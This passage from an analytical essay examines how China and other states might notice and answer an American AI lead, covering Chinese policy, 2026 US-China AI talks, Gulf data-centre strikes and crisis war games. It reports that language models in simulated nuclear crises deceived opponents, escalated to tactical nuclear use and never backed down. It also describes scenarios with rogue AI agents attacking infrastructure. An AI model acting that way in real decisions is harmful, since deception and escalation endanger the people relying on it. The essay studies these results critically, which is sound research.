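China's known responses were inexpensive. Chinese security companies and universities began building AI agents and training specialists to counter AI-driven cyberattacks, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), published by the trade site ChinaTechNews. The Chinese government also agreed to talks with the United States. In June, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, predicted that China would match Mythos before the end of the year.

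China may also respond by restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering this. If American researchers couldn't download those models, they would find it harder to anticipate another Chinese advance like DeepSeek's.

### Whether Chinese leaders expect superintelligence to be decisive

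China would have the strongest reason to stop an American project if its leaders thought superintelligence would permanently settle the balance of power. Most specialists think China's leaders don't believe this, though some are less sure than they were. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) asked a dozen specialists about the question. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told him that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Americans, by contrast, interpret every new result as evidence of how close AGI is.

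Chinese policy documents mostly support Sheehan. The 2017 plan treats AI as a strategic technology that will strengthen the economy and the armed forces. The State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI agents and new smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, did call for attention to *tongyong* AI, but the word can mean either "general" or "general-purpose".

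Xi warned in a speech in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, so he takes at least some of its dangers seriously, but fearing a loss of control is different from expecting the United States to dominate China. Chen listed six AI risks, starting with the more familiar worry that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours and threaten the party's political security.

China's AI companies appear more ambitious than its government. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calls himself an outlier for thinking that the companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in which Liang appeared devoted to building AGI. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on AI that could direct its own improvement.

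Some writers think the idea of an AI race is misleading. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, argues that it obscures a Chinese approach shaped by decades of using science to develop the country and strengthen the state. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds Chinese developers competing in other ways, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Qian, in an earlier essay that Thompson quotes, found that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to come through robots and experience of the physical world, while Silicon Valley expects software to improve itself rapidly. She suggests that each country imagines the kind of AGI that suits its own strengths, and may therefore fail to recognise what the other is building. If so, China could mistake the start of an American intelligence explosion for an improvement in office software.

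China's chip purchases suggest that it expects a long competition in which the United States might cut off supplies at any time. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200 chips while it tried to develop its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China's government expected superintelligence to decide the outcome within two or three years, it would probably buy every good chip it could get.

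None of this rules out a private belief that superintelligence would be decisive, since a government that was behind would have good reason to hide that belief while it caught up. Still, Delaney put a 70% chance on China expecting American superintelligence to disempower it, and the public evidence suggests that this is too high for today's Chinese leaders. He also expected their awareness to grow, and the reaction to Mythos is some evidence that he was right.

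American leaders seem closer to believing that losing the AI race would be decisive. According to Sheehan, Bessent has said that it would all be over if the United States lost the race to China. Sheehan doubts that losing would have this effect, and says nuclear security specialists find the idea hard to accept.

### The 2026 pacing debate and the US-China dialogue

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that the slowdown would require cooperation with China, but that the United States should keep its restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

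WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Global Times called Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" on Sunday, and that the Chinese foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering the next day. Trump also rejected a slowdown that Monday because he thought it might let China overtake the United States.

The Chinese interpretation was hostile but had some basis, since Amodei did want to preserve the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power. It is hard to persuade a rival that a pause is for everyone's safety if the proposal also keeps that rival behind.

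American and Chinese negotiators still discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi visited Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 26 September, after a three-day summit, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue scheduled for November.

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because "artificial" sounds fake to him. But Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The new name is not evidence that Xi now believes in superintelligence.

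CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was ahead by at least a year, perhaps two. That lead is well above the published estimates for released models, though he may have had unreleased ones in mind. His claim gave China more reason to worry about the lead, and he made it while refusing to share the technology.

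Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. A call from the other side could then prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel would do little to reveal a secret project, because a country in the lead would have no reason to report one that was going well.

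The November meeting produced little more. Four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, negotiators had still not announced an agreement on what the channel would cover. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. China threatened countermeasures, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Xi as eager to preserve his relationship with Trump.

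Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start.

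Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that talks are difficult because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. His argument resembles Bas and Coe's finding that states make fewer deals in the middle of a weapons programme than near its beginning or end.

### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Neither the United States nor China is known to have attacked the other's data centres, but Iran has attacked American-owned ones. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon confirmed the damage (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026; Associated Press in Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider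 (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

The attacks show that drones can disable a modern data centre. Amazon divides its data centres in each region into separate zones so that customers' services can keep running if one fails, but the attacks knocked out two of the three zones in its Emirati region. This disrupted banking, payments and food delivery. Later that month, drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain service again, and Amazon helped customers move to servers elsewhere, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). An AI company with spare chips in another country could likewise move a training run there.

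It is less clear whether the attacks disrupted American military operations, as TechRadar reported. The US military ran an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but did not disclose any effect on its operations, as *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes.

The Iranian drone strikes that damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain are weak evidence about preventive attacks on AI programmes. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) reports that Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before. Already at war, Iran had much less to lose from escalation than China would have if it bombed a data centre in Virginia in peacetime. Destroying the sites also would not have kept the United States from training its next model.

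### Small leads and secret responses

None of the advances in these episodes gave either country a decisive strategic advantage. If China can match an American cyber model in about seven months, it loses relatively little by taking five months to issue a public warning. The same delay could be disastrous in an intelligence explosion. But a government that understood the danger might act much faster than it did over AlphaGo or Mythos, so these delays are poor predictors of its response to a larger threat.

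The public record also leaves out most covert action. In September 2026 American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. This alleged response to American advances became public because the victims complained, but a victim of sabotage might not know that anything had happened. Stuxnet had been damaging Iranian centrifuges for at least a year before outside researchers discovered it in 2010.

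## What war games and crisis exercises show

No AI advance so far has been decisive, so researchers have to use invented scenarios to study how officials would respond to one. In a war game, players take the roles of governments or companies and make decisions as events unfold. A tabletop exercise is usually shorter and consists mostly of discussion, often by one group advising one government. Both formats mainly test the middle of the five steps a rival has to take, because the organisers usually tell the players about the advance and nobody has to carry out the response.

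### RAND's Day After exercises

The best-documented series is RAND's Day After AGI exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation required. They usually play the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend one to the president. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse, and they advise the president again.

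Rich Girven of RAND reports that his team ran 52 of these exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at about 13 players per exercise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of simulations, so the published reports probably cover only a small share of them. Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction, which is a good reason not to treat the results as forecasts.

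RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. Players advising the United States first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months, which meant the United States might fall behind. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, so the United States might already be ahead.

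Two Moonshots provides no evidence about detection, because the players were told about the Chinese programme at the start. Real analysts would more likely have to infer such a programme from construction and equipment orders.

Predd and colleagues report that players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true. Their estimates of the time available to respond depended on how they defined AGI. Two officials with the same intelligence report could therefore disagree about whether the country had to act at once.

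Players who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. They also gave more serious thought to measures that would help American AI companies but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity recommended holding back Chinese AI or speeding up American AI. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

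The bargaining model predicts this, since a state has more reason to fight when more of the future is at stake. But the players' existing beliefs might also explain it. An official who already distrusts China might both expect a lasting advantage and favour aggressive measures, without the expectation causing the preference. RAND could test this by telling a random half of the groups that intelligence agencies expect the advantage to last for decades, and telling the other half that the agencies expect rivals to catch up within a year. If the two halves then made different recommendations, the briefing would be the likely cause.

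### An attack with no known attacker

The Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times, is a better test of interpretation. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack.

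The players knew an attack had happened, but they had to decide who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and thought the United States should move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess might have provoked the country whose help it needed most.

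Players in all four groups suggested investing in faster ways to identify the source of AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. A government worried about a rival's AI could use the same approach while still working out what the evidence meant.

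These players said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour stronger preventive action, even if it was disruptive. A government unsure whether its power is declining may hesitate, but these players already had 26 dead and were worried about the next day. A rival that had found only a suspicious data centre would be under much less pressure. RAND could measure interpretation directly by recording each player's best guess about the attacker before the second turn and counting how many were right.

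Both scenarios made finding a response easier than it would be in reality, because players began with a list of options from their staffs, though they could also propose their own. A group that starts with such a list is unlikely to reveal which options its government would have overlooked.

Some other exercises in this format don't involve a rival's lead. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 participants in ten exercises faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.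 The European exercises still show that senior officials outside the United States will take part, which matters because American players can't show how another government would behave.

### Intelligence Rising

The game Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, which play technology companies and governments such as China and the United States, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The teams compete to develop "radically transformative AI", which would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

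The game's developers drew their findings from the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. The technology companies generally raced each other, and they emphasised safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The developers have become more concerned about this over time.

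"Sometimes" could mean three games or 20. If the facilitators had counted ten games out of 43 in which governments used force, one could estimate that governments in similar games do so between about 13% and 38% of the time. Without a count, the estimate depends on the memories of the facilitators, who probably remember a war better than a quiet game.

The game was also designed to explore a race and to raise awareness of AI's catastrophic risks, so it is weak evidence that a race would develop in reality. The players' use of force is more informative, because the game doesn't require a losing government to attack. But every player knows from the start that transformative AI is possible and that the others are trying to build it. China's actual leaders probably don't expect transformative AI, so the game is best treated as evidence of what governments might do once they were convinced it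 was possible.

The facilitators also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. If this is true, sabotage would be a poor substitute for negotiation. But the facilitators decide how much a disruption slows a project in the game, so the finding partly reflects what they already believed.

Intelligence Rising tests the search for options better than RAND's exercises do, because players think of many of their own moves. The table compares the three exercises most relevant to a rival's response.

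| Exercise | Runs | How players learned of the threat | Steps tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Intelligence reports on China's programme | Interpreting and deciding |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | An obvious attack by an unknown attacker | Interpreting and deciding |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Open competition between teams | Finding options and deciding |

### Language models as players

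Language models appeal to researchers who want larger samples of war games. A model can play hundreds of games overnight, whereas it is difficult to assemble 13 officials for an afternoon.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of the same model play eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models in scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. All five models tended to escalate, even when the scenario began without conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most advanced model in the study was GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

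*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution, is more useful for judging whether models can replace people. The researchers ran a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, then gave language models the same scenario. The models and the experts largely agreed on the broad response but differed considerably on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model the researchers used and whether it decided directly or first wrote out a discussion between imaginary players.

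The simulated discussions between players were strangely harmonious. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. This is a serious weakness in a substitute for a government, because a simulation that produces much the same results for reckless and cautious leaders won't predict what either would do.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a nuclear crisis game with newer models and published the results in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports that nuclear escalation occurred in nearly every scenario and that the study had not been peer reviewed.

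In 20 of 21 war games between AI models, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, but full-scale nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing badly. The models also tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what their opponents believed. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply.

These results don't show that human leaders would do the same. No government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, although several have fought wars or faced crises in which they could have. The models can reproduce the arguments of nuclear strategists, but unlike human leaders, they don't risk the destruction of their cities. Payne himself thinks such simulations need calibrating against what we know about human reasoning.

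Models may also behave too rationally in other respects. In a war game about Arctic defence for the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI system played Russia. The organisers gave it a basic behavioural model of Russia's priorities, institutions and reasons to avoid escalation. It still tended to behave like a highly rational state, and could underrepresent leaders' psychology, the regime's interests and political volatility. Such a model is therefore weak evidence of whether a rival would respond rationally, because its responses largely presuppose that the rival would.

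Models look more useful for finding options. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI system and human players separately acted as the US National Security Council during a crisis over Taiwan. The AI consistently offered a broad range of responses, occasionally including some that the humans would have adopted if they had thought of them. This is direct evidence that people overlooked options they would have wanted, even while trying to think of everything relevant. The system was unreliable and ignored some questions, but it was much weaker than current models.

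CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a similar result from 2026, when an AI agent played China against members of the US Congress. The agent first focused on disrupting the private contractors that move supplies for the American military. While the Americans defended a wide range of targets, the agent attacked AI-enabled logistics software that nobody had protected. It targeted the data used to forecast demand and schedule cargo, so that the Americans would make bad decisions, not merely run short of supplies.

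A model may find an option that Chinese officers might not have thought of. But governments are starting to use these models too, and a rival whose staff routinely asked one for ideas would overlook fewer options. A leader that was counting on its rival to overlook one would then have less reason to race.

### Why the results are hard to generalise

Six runs are too few to estimate how often a government would take a particular action. If none of six groups recommended bombing a data centre, the true share among similar groups could plausibly be as high as 39%. Counting players instead of groups doesn't help much, because people in the same room influence each other, and one persuasive former general could change a whole group's recommendation.

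The choice of players matters too. Smith and colleagues list 50 participants across the four Robot Insurgency exercises, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 analysts. In one exercise, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND looked first for officials whose offices had worked on AI policy, then added people from other agencies, some because they had shown an interest in AI. This makes the discussion better informed, but a real cabinet would include people who thought superintelligence was science fiction or had never thought about it.

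A facilitator can influence the outcome without meaning to. In RAND's exercises, the facilitator plays the national security advisor and leads the discussion of objectives and options, and a group may spend half an hour on a question because the facilitator raised it. Analysts then decide from the notes which issues mattered most. They also record capabilities that participants only implied were useful, which leaves a lot of room for judgment. RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs, so even its four runs weren't exact repetitions.

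Nobody dies if the players in a war game are wrong, so some may recommend an attack that they would never order in office. Others may be especially cautious because they want to look responsible in front of colleagues. The exercises also leave out most of the delay in a real decision, because players at a two-hour meeting don't have to wait for lawyers, consult allies or persuade a busy president.

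In most of these games, the players who represent China or Russia are not Chinese or Russian officials. A retired American diplomat playing the Chinese president can show what Americans expect China to do, but a leading state that relied on this might only confirm its own mistaken expectations.

A small exercise can still be valuable if it reveals something planners had missed, as the French map exercise of 1938 did. It doesn't need a large sample to show that something could happen, but claims about how often governments would notice an advance, or respond to it with force, do require a large sample.

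A larger and more controlled war game, about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, had 580 human players. The organisers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon to use against the enemy's systems and whether its own systems were vulnerable. Teams that feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, though they were more inclined to automate their forces or let junior commanders decide. Teams with a cyber weapon posed the greater danger because they became overconfident and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Because the organisers controlled who had the weapon, this result is stronger evidence than a comparison between players who already held different views.

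### A test of detection

None of the exercises above shows how likely a government is to notice a rival's advance. An invitation to a "Day After AGI" exercise is enough to make players expect AI to be the problem. A real test would have to hide the advance among ordinary news.

Suppose researchers recruit 56 teams of five people for an exercise on international affairs, without mentioning AI. Each team plays a country's intelligence staff and reads 60 short reports for each month of a simulated year. Most are about elections, harvests, ship movements and company results. For half the teams, chosen at random, ten of the 720 reports describe signs of another country's secret AI advance. For example, a data centre might use more electricity while its owner's sales fall, or several well-known researchers might stop publishing. The other teams, the control group, instead read ten reports of similar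 events with innocent explanations, such as researchers who stopped publishing because they left to start a company.

Each month, every team writes down the three developments that most deserve its government's attention, how likely each is, and what the government should do. The question has to be open-ended, because asking about AI would alert the players. The people running the sessions shouldn't know which teams have the hidden advance. Paying teams for accurate forecasts would give them some reason to take care, though far less than a real crisis would.

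The answers would separate several steps that existing exercises combine. A team might mention the electricity figures in March, connect them with AI in July and think of a response in September, or it might mention the figures and go no further. A third group of teams could be told about the advance at the start, as the players were in Two Moonshots. If these teams recommended a response after one month on average and the others took seven, detection and interpretation would account for about six months of the delay.

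The control group is essential because nervous teams may report secret programmes that don't exist. Suppose 60% of teams whose rival has a hidden advance report one, but so do 25% of control teams, whose rival has none. A report would then be only 2.4 times as likely when there is an advance as when there isn't. A government that was 10% sure of an advance beforehand should be only 21% sure after such a report. Without the control group, the researchers would know only the 60% figure, which makes the reports seem more reliable than they are.

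With 28 teams in each of the two main groups, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 60% versus 25%. That requires 280 players, fewer than half as many as the cyber-nuclear game had. Adding 28 teams that knew about the advance from the start would bring the total to 420.

The hardest part would be writing the clues. Researchers have to decide what a secret advance would look like, and they could easily make it too obvious or impossible to find. They could first test the reports on language models to check that the clues were sufficient. They could also disguise a historical case, such as the disappearance of nuclear physics papers in the early 1940s, by changing the subject and the dates. The evidence would then be closer to what a real government had, although some players might recognise the case.

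A real intelligence service would probably do worse than the teams, because its analysts have to stay alert for years and most of what they watch is harmless. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in images resembling baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.
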